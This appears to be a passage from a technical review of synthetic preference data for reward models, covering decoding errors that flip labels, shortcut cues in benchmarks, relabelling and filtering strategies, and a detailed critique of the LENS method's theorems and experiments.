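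They applied this to RewardBench 2, a collection of preference pairs for testing reward models. In its safety subset, apologetic refusals predicted the label with a precision of 1.00. Markdown headers were predictive in the factual accuracy subset, and an instructional opening was predictive in the maths subset. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived.

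Some of these features may be legitimate, since a refusal can be the correct answer to a dangerous request. Ravuru and Srivastava also didn't test whether any reward model uses them. In their experiments on whether one sentence contradicts another, removing a pattern with an odds ratio of 10 had no reliable effect on either of two trained classifiers. A cue in the data therefore makes a shortcut possible, but one has to test the model to find out whether it uses the cue.

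Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test for length in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. They had a language model lengthen good responses without changing the content, then shorten the results again, so that both versions had been rewritten and were meant to differ only in length. On these pairs, a 9-billion-parameter reward model with ordinary training scored 24.6%, and one trained with their method scored 48.0%. A model unaffected by length would score about 50%, so length strongly influenced the ordinary model. They don't state which version counts as correct, so it's unclear whether that model favored longer or shorter responses.

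They also compared the lengthened responses with equally polite and fluent ones that drifted slightly off topic. The ordinary model scored 50.0%, no better than guessing, and their model scored 64.2%. The test used only the helpfulness part of a 300-pair set, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce a score as low as 24.6%.

*reWordBench* (2025) tests a wider range of changes by rewriting the inputs of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, in ways that should leave the correct ranking unchanged. All the top reward models it tested were brittle under these rewrites. Machine-learning models wrote some of the paraphrases, and the paper acknowledges that it couldn't strictly guarantee they kept the original meaning. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from changes in meaning, which decoding can also introduce.

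Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) quantify the loss in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. They rebuilt the unreleased benchmark with its developers' help and tested three ways of training a model based on Gemma 2 9B. The three included RRM, an earlier method that adds training pairs to weaken shortcuts, and Crome, their own method.

| Training | RewardBench accuracy | Rebuilt reWordBench accuracy |
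|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the ordinary model lost two thirds of its advantage over guessing. The 23 kinds of rewrite include added irrelevant text and code comments as well as paraphrases, so the average over all of them doesn't estimate how the model would score on decoded text.

Reward models also fail on fluent, ordinary-looking text. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, searched for responses that should count as preferred but that a reward model scores below the rejected response. They generated text with a language model trained to write preferred responses, choosing among its most probable next tokens at each step by how much each would lower the reward. The search found readable examples that Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 still judged to be the preferred kind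 of response. Random changes to preferred responses usually didn't produce such cases. A text decoder doesn't search for a reward model's weaknesses, so its errors would probably expose them less often than this method did.

The best opposing evidence comes from *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026). A language model wrote both responses in each of its 2,830 pairs. The chosen response meets the particular user's criteria, and the rejected one avoids them. Ma and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct paraphrase every response, then ran six reward models on both versions. Accuracy changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, within the sampling error of about 3 points. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models respond to meaning and not to surface cues.

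This is encouraging for decoding both responses, because the same model rewrote both responses in each pair and any shared effect on the scores could cancel. It is weaker evidence that the wording didn't affect the scores, because accuracy would stay the same if paraphrasing turned 10% of pairs from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right. The accuracies on the original responses also differ from the paper's main results for the same models, by more than 6 points in two cases, and the paper doesn't explain why.

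In a test more relevant to training, they trained simple classifiers to pick the chosen response using only style, such as the frequencies of words like "the" and "of". These classifiers were right 61% to 65% of the time, about as often as the six reward models, which scored 60% to 68%. The comparison is uneven because only the classifiers had trained on pairs from this benchmark. But a reward model trained on decoded pairs could also learn their style.

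All of these tests gave rewritten text to reward models that were already trained. None of the work described so far trained a reward model on text decoded from altered embeddings. Tao and colleagues come closest. They compare LENS, their method of making new pairs as vectors, with a baseline that makes new pairs as text, but the baseline generates new responses instead of decoding embeddings. The claim that decoding errors damage reward models therefore rests on the derivations above and on indirect evidence. The algebra of margins and flips holds under its assumptions, but the size of the damage in practice is unknown.

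### Relabelling after decoding

The most direct way to fix flipped labels is to discard the old label and ask a person or a language model which decoded text is better. This helps only if the new judge is wrong less often than decoding reverses which text is better.

A judge's error rate depends heavily on whether it is given the original labellers' criteria. When Ma and colleagues gave a Qwen model each user's criteria, it agreed with human ratings of which response was better in 97.5% of pairs. Without the criteria or the user's history, the best model they tested reached at most 76% on any subject. If decoding flips 24% of pairs, a judge with the criteria would leave about 2.5% of labels wrong, while one without the criteria or history would leave about as many wrong as before. The 97.5% figure may be optimistic for decoded pairs, since people rated the chosen responses far above the rejected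 ones on these criteria.

A weak judge is more useful as a filter. Suppose decoding flips 24% of pairs, the judge is wrong on 25%, and these errors are independent. Keeping only the pairs where the judge agrees with the old label retains 63% of the pairs, of which 9.5% are mislabeled. In practice, both kinds of error would concentrate on close pairs, so the improvement would be smaller and the filter would remove many of the subtle comparisons.

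Some existing methods filter in the opposite direction. Crome keeps new pairs on which a baseline reward model is uncertain or wrong, because the model can learn the most from them. Pathmanathan and Huang likewise keep only the variants that their reward model ranks incorrectly. Both methods create responses whose preference order is known, so when the reward model disagrees with the label, the model is usually wrong. With decoded text, the label may be wrong instead. If 8% of labels are wrong and the baseline ranks 80% of pairs correctly, then 26% of the pairs on which it disagrees with the label are mislabelled, so keeping only those pairs would roughly triple the error rate.

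Relabelling also does not remove artifacts that appear in only one response of a pair. If only the rejected response was decoded and it came out garbled, an accurate judge will confirm that it is worse, and the garbling will still predict the label. Because every pair needs a new judgement, relabelling loses some of the savings that made decoding attractive.

### Round-trip filtering

A developer can re-embed each decoded response and discard it if the new embedding is too far from the altered vector. This should catch large errors, such as text on another subject, but it is poor at detecting false details, so it will miss many of the errors that flip preference labels.

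The filter can also create a new bias. Long and detailed responses are harder to decode, so more of them will fail. A developer who drops the failed responses and re-pairs the rest may compare short preferred responses with long rejected ones. Dropping both members of a pair when either fails avoids these mismatches, but the remaining data will still be skewed towards simple text.

A distance threshold is more defensible if the developer has tested how well it predicts label flips. The developer could decode 300 labelled pairs, have people judge the decoded text, and measure how the flip rate rises with round-trip distance. This would cost $30 to $210 at the annotation costs reported for Skywork-Reward-V2. If the overall flip rate is 8%, the estimate would have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a usable decoder from an unusable one, but setting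 a threshold would require more pairs.

Lu and colleagues use a different check that could detect responses that have drifted away from the prompt. They trained a network to predict the embedding of a prompt from a representation of the response. They call it a decoder, but it outputs a vector, not text. They tested it on good responses and on versions that a language model had made longer or more flattering, and its prediction was more accurate for the original 87.7% of the time. It did no better than chance at telling chosen responses from rejected ones, so it can't replace a preference label. They also warn that a response can be on topic and false, so "use hot water" would probably pass this check.

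### Training the reward model to ignore the decoder

Crome's tie labels suggest a way to reduce reliance on artifacts. For two responses with a margin of Δ, the tie loss is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

A developer could train the reward model to ignore the decoder's style by pairing each response with its own decoded version and labeling the pair a tie. The cross-entropy loss on a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.55 when they differ by 3.

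But if decoding has turned "cold" into "hot", the tie label trains the model to rate the two instructions as equally good. Srivastava and colleagues raise the same objection to tie labels for paraphrases, because a rewrite can accidentally change the content. Their main alternative is to place two responses under an unrelated prompt and label them a tie. Neither the cold-water nor the hot-water advice answers a question about the capital of Peru, so a tie is correct whatever the decoder changed. In their experiments, every kind of tie label they tried made the reward model more robust than training without tie labels, and unrelated prompts gave the best score on RewardBench. They used text rewritten by a language model, so the method still needs testing on decoded text.

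Researchers can also look for artifacts before training by fitting one style-only classifier, like those of Ma and colleagues, to the original pairs and another to the decoded pairs. If the second predicts the labels much better, decoding has added a cue. The pattern search in *UNMASK* could then help identify the cue, although it finds only patterns that a short program can express. After training, the reward model needs to be tested on human-labelled responses that have never been through the decoder, because a model that relies on the cue would also score well on decoded pairs.

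### Correct text with different tokens

A pipeline can preserve a response's text exactly and still change its token sequence. The preference label remains correct, because judges compare the text. A reward model that does its own tokenization also gets the same input.

In reinforcement learning, a language model (the policy) writes answers, and training makes the tokens of successful answers more probable. The policy might write "The" as the two tokens "T" and "he". If the pipeline passes on only the text, the trainer will encode it as the single token "The" and use the same reward to update the probability of a token that the policy didn't choose.

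Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, computed one update of Qwen2.5-0.5B on a batch of addition problems, then another on the same answers with some tokens split in two. Splitting about one token in 25 moved the update 0.556 times as far as switching to a different batch of answers did. Splitting a third of the tokens moved it 0.945 times as far. The changes also pointed partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so they might not average out over a training run.

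Real pipelines change far fewer tokens than Dong and Qin's main experiment, which split at least 3% of them. When they decoded and re-encoded answers from four models, up to 5.2% of answers changed in a given setting, but never more than 0.08% of tokens. Their ratios therefore show how sensitive an update is but don't estimate the usual damage.

The effect of split tokens on final accuracy is unresolved. In each of 18 pairs of training runs on school maths problems, one run used the original tokens and the other had a tenth of them split. The run with the original tokens was more accurate in 14 pairs. Across all 18, its accuracy was higher by an average of 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8. Developers can avoid splitting tokens this way by passing the original token numbers to the trainer along with the text.

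## Training reward models on vectors without decoding them

A reward model can score embeddings directly, so a developer can alter the embeddings of labelled responses and train on them without decoding them into text. This avoids decoding errors. But the altered embeddings keep the original responses' labels, and nobody can read the embeddings to check that those labels still fit.

### Small networks on stored embeddings

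A conventional reward model is a language model whose final layer outputs a score instead of next-token probabilities, and training updates weights throughout the model. To use less compute, the developer can run a "frozen" language model, whose weights are not updated, once over every response, store the embeddings, and train only a small network that converts an embedding into a score. Both methods use the same Bradley–Terry loss.

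Sun, Shen and colleagues argue in *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) that researchers should use this design more. Their typical network passes an embedding of 2,048 numbers through two hidden layers of 256 units each, which needs about 590,000 weights (2,048 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256). They timed the training of several reward models on 10,000 samples and their evaluation on 4,000.

| Reward model | CPU | V100 GPU |
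|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on embeddings | 8 seconds | – |
| Small network on embeddings | 28 seconds | 33 seconds |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | Over 2 hours | 879 seconds |
| Gemma 2B, fine-tuned with LoRA | – | 4,755 seconds |

LoRA already saves money by training small added matrices instead of all the weights. The first two rows appear to leave out the time to compute the embeddings, so the saving is largest when many models reuse the same embeddings. Sun and colleagues trained and evaluated 12,000 small reward models on one CPU server in about 22 hours to re-test earlier findings about averaging several models.

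The accuracy comparison used responses to prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. A strong existing reward model labelled pairs of these responses, with deliberate errors in 5% to 45% of the labels. The small networks beat a fine-tuned GPT-2 in every setting. They matched a fine-tuned Gemma 2B on harmlessness but did worse on helpfulness, where Gemma gained more from additional labels and from more accurate ones.

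A plausible reason is that a frozen embedding reflects what is useful for predicting text, which may leave out some of what makes an answer helpful or make it hard to extract. Fine-tuning can change the embedding if there are enough good labels. Sun and colleagues discuss the success of such end-to-end training as an alternative to their view, and accept that cheaper computing may eventually make their approach obsolete.

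A small network trained on raw hidden states may also generalize poorly to unfamiliar responses. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared such a network with one that receives only selected features. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They counted how often each direction was active in preferred and rejected responses, then kept the 128 most typical of preferred responses and the 128 most typical of rejected ones. The reward network received the dot products of a hidden state with these 256 directions.

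The table shows results with Gemma 2 9B. "Accuracy" is the share of held-out preference pairs the reward model ranks correctly. For "alignment", the researchers used the reward model to filter pairs the language model had written, trained the language model on the pairs that remained, and tested its preferences or truthfulness.

| Input to the reward network | Measure | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
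|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | Accuracy | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Selected directions | Accuracy | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Whole hidden state | Alignment | 78.7% | 59.5% | 64.9% |
| Selected directions | Alignment | 79.9% | 60.4% | 65.2% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that scores drop more with whole hidden states when the responses come from a new source. The pattern is consistent across the three datasets, but the differences are small. With about 1,000 test pairs, a score of 79% has a standard error of 1.3 points, which is as large as the biggest gap. If they are right, the result also matters for altered embeddings, because a reward model trained partly on altered embeddings has to score real ones when it is used.

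### How LENS makes new pairs

Tao and colleagues add synthetic pairs to the frozen-embedding design with their method LENS. Their main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B, whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers.

1. The language model embeds the preferred and the rejected response of a labelled pair.
2. An encoder compresses each embedding to a code of 16 numbers. It belongs to a variational autoencoder, so it outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number. Both kinds of response share the encoder's hidden layer of 64 units, but preferred responses have one output layer and rejected responses have another.
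3. The program adds Gaussian noise to each code several times and keeps the variants that are most probable under the autoencoder's own distribution.
4. A vector decoder, shared by both kinds of response, turns each noisy code back into 4,096 numbers.
5. The new preferred vector and the new rejected vector become a preference pair.
6. A network with 256 hidden units trains on the original and new pairs together.

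Suppose each code were one number instead of 16. The advice to use salt and cold water has the code 0.8, and the advice to buy another shirt has the code −0.4. Noise might change these to 0.85 and −0.50. The vector decoder then turns the noisy codes into two new embeddings, and the first keeps the label "preferred".

The autoencoder trains before any of this, on a loss with three parts:

loss = reconstruction error + β × KL divergence + γ × separation term

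The reconstruction error and KL divergence work as they do in CALM, except that the decoder reconstructs an embedding instead of tokens. The separation term pushes the codes of preferred and rejected responses apart, so that noise is less likely to move a code from one group into the other. The weights β and γ apply to the last two terms, and the paper uses γ = 0.1.

### How much of the margin survives

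The first of the paper's two theorems limits how much smaller the reward margin can be for a synthetic pair than for the original pair. Let r* be the best scoring function that the small network could represent, e an original embedding, and ê its synthetic version. The bound follows in three steps.

Noise moves the code by some distance, which is at most t with high probability. If the vector decoder stretches distances by at most a factor L_g, its output moves by at most L_g t. Even without noise, the decoder's output misses the original embedding by up to ε, the reconstruction error. Together,

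‖ê − e‖ ≤ L_g t + ε.

The theorem then assumes that r* changes gradually. For any two embeddings a and b, the scores differ by at most L_r‖a − b‖^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Each response's score can therefore change by at most L_r(L_g t + ε)^α. In the worst case, the preferred response loses that much and the rejected one gains it, so

new margin ≥ old margin − 2L_r(L_g t + ε)^α.

For codes of d numbers and noise with standard deviation σ, the paper uses

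t = σ√(d + 2√(d ln(4/δ)) + 2 ln(4/δ)),

where δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails for a given pair. With d = 16 and δ = 0.05, ln(4/δ) is 4.38, the square root is 6.44, and t is 6.44σ.

Tao and colleagues give two values for σ. Their description of the experiments sets the noise *variance* to 0.01, which makes σ = 0.1 and t = 0.64. A later part of the appendix gives 0.01 as the *standard deviation*, which makes t = 0.064. The example command in the official code, deeplearning-wisc's *LENS*, also uses a standard deviation of 0.01.

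The reconstruction error is a bigger problem. The theorem requires the worst error over all embeddings, but the reported 0.83 is the average squared distance on held-out embeddings. Its square root, 0.91, is a typical distance, and many embeddings will have larger errors. If the software also averaged over the 4,096 coordinates, as mean squared error code often does, the typical distance would be √(0.83 × 4,096) ≈ 58.

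The paper's list of estimated constants doesn't include L_r, L_g or α, so the bound can't be evaluated. For example, if L_g = α = 1, the typical error is 0.91, and the original margin is 2.86 (the average the researchers measured), the bound guarantees a positive new margin only if L_r is below 0.92 for σ = 0.1, or below 1.47 for σ = 0.01. If the typical error is 58, L_r has to be below 0.024. The theorem establishes that small enough changes preserve the order of a pair, but not that the changes in LENS are small enough.

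For a more informative, direct measurement, the researchers scored original and synthetic pairs with a reward model trained on 100,000 preference pairs. The average margin was 2.86 for the original pairs and 2.64 for the synthetic ones, and 93.9% of the pairs kept their order. That is a good result, but the reward model reads the same kind of embedding, so it may overlook the same details. Its training data probably also included the original pairs.

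If the other 6.1% are wrong labels and are spread evenly, about 1,300 synthetic pairs would be as informative as 1,000 clean ones by the earlier formula. But synthetic pairs aren't independent. The eight versions of a pair all copy one human judgement, so any mistake the annotator made is probably in all eight.

### A reversed inequality

The second theorem is supposed to show that synthetic pairs improve the reward model if there are enough original ones. The proof has an error, and the paper's measurements lead to the opposite conclusion.

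Let N be the number of original pairs and kN the number after adding synthetic ones. The estimation error is how much the trained model's average loss exceeds that of the best possible model. For the original data, the proof bounds it by

C₁√(C₂ / N).

Here C₁ is a constant, and C₂ is the embedding size plus a small term for the confidence level. Adding synthetic data shrinks this part but introduces a bias, because synthetic embeddings differ from real ones:

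C₁√(C₂ / (kN)) + ((k − 1)/k) × B₀N^(−p).

The exponent p describes how quickly the autoencoder's reconstruction error falls with more training data. Dividing the second bound by the first gives

1/√k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρN^(½ − p), where ρ = B₀ / (C₁√C₂).

With unlimited synthetic data, this ratio approaches ρN^(½ − p). Synthetic data improves the bound if that is below 1, which means

N^(½ − p) < 1/ρ.

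Tao and colleagues measured p ≈ 0.26, so the exponent on the left is 0.24. Raising both sides to the power 1/0.24 keeps the direction of the inequality, so N has to be below (1/ρ)^(1/0.24). The appendix has this inequality reversed, with N above that value.

The paper's other constants are B₀ ≈ 5.63, C₁ ≈ 0.24 and C₂ ≈ 4,099, which give 1/ρ = 2.73 and a threshold of about 66 original pairs. Synthetic data improves the bound only for datasets below this threshold, but the appendix concludes that it can help any dataset with at least 66 pairs. The table shows the ratio of the two bounds, where a value below 1 would mean that synthetic data improves the bound.

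| Original pairs | 8 times the data | Unlimited synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| 66 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.04 | 1.92 |
| 50,000 | 4.66 | 4.92 |

At 1,000 pairs, the size of the original dataset in the main experiments, the ratio is above 1 for every amount of synthetic data.

The corrected direction also makes more sense, because the bias matters more as the original data grows. When that data quadruples, the error from having too few pairs halves, but the bias falls by only about 30%. The appendix's formula would be right if p were above ½, because dividing by a negative exponent reverses the inequality, but the proof explicitly assumes that p is below ½.

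Two other steps make the bound too optimistic. The proof assumes the whole distance between real and synthetic embeddings shrinks with N, but part of that distance is noise, which stays the same size unless someone reduces it. The proof also drops the exponent α, which would make the bias shrink more slowly when α is below 1.

This does not refute the experiments, because both expressions are upper limits on the error, and a method with a worse limit can still have a smaller error. They do conflict mildly with the experiments, however, because their constants come from fits to measured errors. At 1,000 pairs and twice the data, the fitted formulas give an excess loss of 0.81 with synthetic pairs and 0.49 without. But a model that gives every response the same score has a total loss of only 0.69, so the fit probably describes the real errors poorly at this size.

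The conference record carries no correction to the abstract, which still claims a theoretical guarantee that the synthetic pairs "improve reward model generalization". With the measured constants, the proof gives no such guarantee for datasets of realistic size, so the evidence for LENS has to come from its experiments.

### What the experiments found

Tao and colleagues tested LENS on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries. Each trained reward model picked the best of several candidate responses. A separate "gold" reward model from the Skywork family then scored the chosen responses, and the average of these scores is the gold reward.

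For the text baselines, the language model generated new responses, and a reward model trained on over 100,000 samples ranked them. The highest-ranked and lowest-ranked responses became a pair. Two simpler baselines created vectors without an autoencoder. One added noise directly to the embeddings, and the other sampled from a normal distribution fitted to them.

| Synthetic data | Reward model | HH-RLHF, original | HH-RLHF, 8× | TL;DR, original | TL;DR, 8× |
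|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Language model, fine-tuned | 1.49 | 1.93 | 0.69 | 1.23 |
| Text | Small network | 1.43 | 1.73 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| Direct noise | Small network | 1.43 | 1.46 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Normal distribution | Small network | 1.43 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| LENS | Small network | 1.43 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1.48 |

LENS beat the best text baseline by 0.27 on HH-RLHF and 0.25 on TL;DR. The second and last rows are the most useful to compare because both use the same small network. With that network, the text pairs raised the HH-RLHF score by 0.30 and LENS raised it by 0.77. LENS did better even though the text baseline had help from a labelling model that had learned from far more preference data.

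The paper reports an HH-RLHF score of 2.20 ± 0.12 over three runs and calls the 0.12 a variance. If it is, the standard deviation is 0.35, and the gap of 0.27 could easily be chance. If 0.12 is instead the standard deviation, the gap is more than twice the standard deviation. The table gives no spread for the baselines.

Results on other language models suggest that the effect is real. With four times the data, LENS scored 0.09 to 0.31 higher than text synthesis on all six models, from Gemma 2B to Qwen 2.5 14B. Without synthetic data, the small networks scored slightly lower than the fine-tuned models on all six.

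It also helped at every dataset size tested, from 100 to 50,000 original pairs. With 100 pairs, the gold reward rose from 0.68 to 0.93. The corrected second theorem gives no guarantee at these sizes, so it doesn't explain the gain.

The gold reward model is the judge in all of these comparisons, and it can make the same mistakes as the reward models being compared. One further experiment also used GPT-4 as a judge. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a language model, one on responses picked by a LENS reward model and the other on responses picked by a reward model trained with synthetic text. GPT-4 preferred the first copy's answers 61% of the time. The gold rewards were 1.96 for the first copy and 1.62 for the second. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that difference of 0.34 means a 58% chance of winning, which is close to GPT-4's 61%. The paper has no test with human judges.

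A response with a higher gold reward isn't always good. In one of the paper's examples, the LENS reward model chose a summary that ends in stray quotation marks and the words "Stuff to do." Its gold reward was −0.8, compared with −2.3 for the other model's choice.

When the dataset was expanded to eight times its size, LENS made the new pairs 18 times faster than text synthesis, taking 0.2 hours on one A100 GPU instead of 3.6. The whole process took 0.4 hours instead of 5.2. The paper also reports that its model is 16,000 times smaller, comparing the autoencoder's 0.5 million parameters with the 8 billion of the language model that writes text. But LENS needs that language model too, to embed the original responses and every new response the reward model scores.

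Nobody seems to have published an independent replication yet, and anyone attempting one will have to choose between conflicting settings. The example command in deeplearning-wisc's code sets the separation weight to 0.01 instead of the paper's 0.1, trains the autoencoder for 20 passes over the data instead of 100, and gives the reward network 512 hidden units instead of 256. It also selects 50,000 samples but sets a training size of 1,000. If the autoencoder trained on all 50,000 with their labels, a reward model trained on 1,000 pairs would be an unfair baseline. The paper reports the reconstruction error of its main experiments for 1,000 pairs, which suggests this didn't happen in those experiments, but anyone replicating them should check.

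### Noise, smoothness and separation

The researchers also changed the settings of LENS one at a time, with 1,000 original pairs from HH-RLHF and four times the data. The small network scored 1.43 without synthetic pairs.

| Setting | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| Noise variance | 1.63 at 0.001; 1.96 at 0.01; 1.51 at 1.0 |
| KL weight β | 1.48 at 0.1; 1.88 at 0.5; 1.96 at 1; 1.93 at 2; 1.23 at 5 |
| Encoder and vector decoder | 1.47 with everything shared; 1.96 with separate output layers; 1.35 with everything separate |

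With very little noise, the synthetic pairs are near-copies of each other and add little variety. The KL term pulls the codes towards a standard normal distribution, so noise with a variance of 1 is about as large as the differences between responses, and a new code then contains little information about the response it came from.

The KL weight β balances a smooth space against detailed codes, as it does in CALM. Values between 0.5 and 2 all worked well.

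Increasing the separation γ between preferred and rejected codes from 0 to 0.1 improved the gold reward, but values of 0.5 and 1.0 lowered it. Tao and colleagues suggest that stronger separation makes the synthetic pairs trivially easy. This explanation is consistent with the Bradley–Terry loss, which has a very small gradient for pairs with large margins.

Large margins aren't harmful in themselves. Lin, Lu and colleagues, in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue for training on pairs with a clear difference in preference. The two findings are compatible if the source of the difference matters. When one real answer is much better than another, the difference is in their content, but when the autoencoder has pushed two codes apart, part of the difference comes from the training objective and may not occur between real responses.

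### Marks left by the vector decoder

A vector decoder can leave its own artifacts in the vectors, although it can't write a wrong name or repeat a phrase. Two features of LENS make such artifacts likely.

The first is the pair of separate output layers. If the same response passes through the encoder twice, once as preferred and once as rejected, the two layers produce different codes because their weights differ, and the vector decoder turns these codes into different embeddings. A reward model trained on such a pair could learn to tell the layers apart, even though the responses are identical. This is another form of the one-sided artifact in decoded text, because every preferred vector has passed through one layer and every rejected vector through the other.

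This could go wrong in the wine-stain example if the two answers differ only in "cold water" and "hot water", and 16 numbers aren't enough to keep that difference. With one shared output layer, the two synthetic vectors would be almost identical apart from the noise, and the reward model would learn nothing from the pair. The vectors would still differ if each came from a separate layer, but the reward model would then learn to tell which layer produced each vector.

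Almost all of the gain required separate output layers. In the ablation with everything shared, the gold reward was 1.47, barely above the 1.43 without synthetic data.

A more favourable reading is that, because the layers learned from labelled pairs, the difference between the layers may reflect how good answers really differ from bad ones. The reward model would then learn something true about preferences, and more clearly than it would from 1,000 noisy pairs. The higher gold rewards support this reading, because the test used embeddings of real responses that had never passed through the autoencoder, and a reward model that had learned only a meaningless mark would not choose better responses.

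The second feature is the vector decoder's small size. Its last step turns 64 hidden units into 4,096 numbers. If that step is linear, as is usual, all its outputs lie in a flat 64-dimensional slice of the embedding space, whereas real embeddings can vary in all 4,096 dimensions. A simple classifier could therefore probably distinguish synthetic from real vectors almost perfectly. This difference alone doesn't reveal which response in a pair is preferred, since both are synthetic.

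It may even explain some of the benefit. With 1,000 pairs and 4,096 numbers per embedding, a linear scoring function can almost always fit every label, including the wrong ones, by using coincidental differences between responses. Synthetic pairs remove most of these differences and focus training on a few dozen directions that vary a lot across responses. If so, LENS helps mainly by simplifying the embeddings and less by adding examples. The direct-noise baseline doesn't test this because it keeps all 4,096 directions.

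A few cheap experiments could separate these explanations.

- *Swapped layers.* Pass the same real response through both output layers, decode both codes, and score the results. The true margin is zero, so any consistent difference comes from the layers.
- *Fewer directions.* Project the original embeddings onto their 16 or 64 most variable directions and train the reward model on those, without synthetic pairs. If this scores close to 1.96, the new pairs add little.
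- *Reconstruction without noise.* Train on original pairs and their reconstructions. This would show how much of the gain needs altered vectors at all.

### Other methods that score internal vectors

Some related methods also work with a reward model's internal variables, but none repeats the LENS experiment. *VRM* (2026) describes a reward model that infers low-dimensional features of a response, such as logical coherence, as hidden variables. The model uses variational inference, the technique behind variational autoencoders, to model how people judge responses, whereas LENS uses the technique to make new training pairs.

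The closest parallels are in image generation. A diffusion model's unfinished image is a noisy vector, which an ordinary reward model can score only after it is decoded into pixels. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*, use the diffusion model itself as the reward model, which scores the noisy vectors directly.

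*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* takes this further with DiNa-LRM, a reward model whose preference probabilities move closer to 50% when its input is noisier. It uses a Thurstone model, a relative of Bradley–Terry in which each item's score has a normal distribution. If both scores have standard deviation s, the preferred item wins with probability Φ(margin / (s√2)), where the margin is the difference between the mean scores. At a margin of 1, the probability is 98% for s = 0.35 but only 76% for s = 1.

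LENS, by contrast, labels every synthetic pair with the same high confidence, however far the noise moved it. Lowering that confidence as the noise grows might reduce the harm from the 6% of pairs whose order changes.

### Pairs that nobody can read

When synthetic data is text, a developer who finds that a reward model favours hot water for wine stains can search the training pairs for "hot water". *RMBoost* (Jun, Yang and colleagues, 2025), for example, generates synthetic preference pairs as text, so a person can read any pair and correct its label. A person can't do this when each synthetic example is a list of 4,096 numbers, because nobody can tell by looking at the numbers whether they still stand for good advice, or for any advice.

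Relabelling is the most direct repair for decoded pairs whose order has changed, but human annotators and language-model judges can't relabel vectors, because both need text. Another reward model can rescore the vectors, as Tao and colleagues did with their larger one. But if that model already exists, a developer might as well use it instead of training a new one. If its input is the same embeddings, it will also lack any information they leave out.

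Developers can still check synthetic vectors indirectly. Each vector comes from a known original response, so a developer can record that response and read it instead. This would catch mistakes in the original labels but not changes caused by noise or reconstruction. They could also look up the real response nearest to each synthetic vector. If many preferred vectors lie closest to rejected responses, the noise is too strong. Decoding a sample of the vectors into text could give a rough impression of their content, and decoding errors would do less damage because the text wouldn't be used for training.

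The vectors also work only with the language model that computed them, so a developer who replaces or fine-tunes that model has to remake the autoencoder, the synthetic pairs and the reward model. Tao and colleagues call this reliance on fixed embeddings their method's main limitation. It is most serious in reinforcement learning, where the language model changes throughout training. The developer can keep a frozen copy to compute embeddings, as with any separate reward model, but then has to run both models. Even then, the responses will become less like those the reward model was trained on, and synthetic vectors made at the start won't reflect this change.
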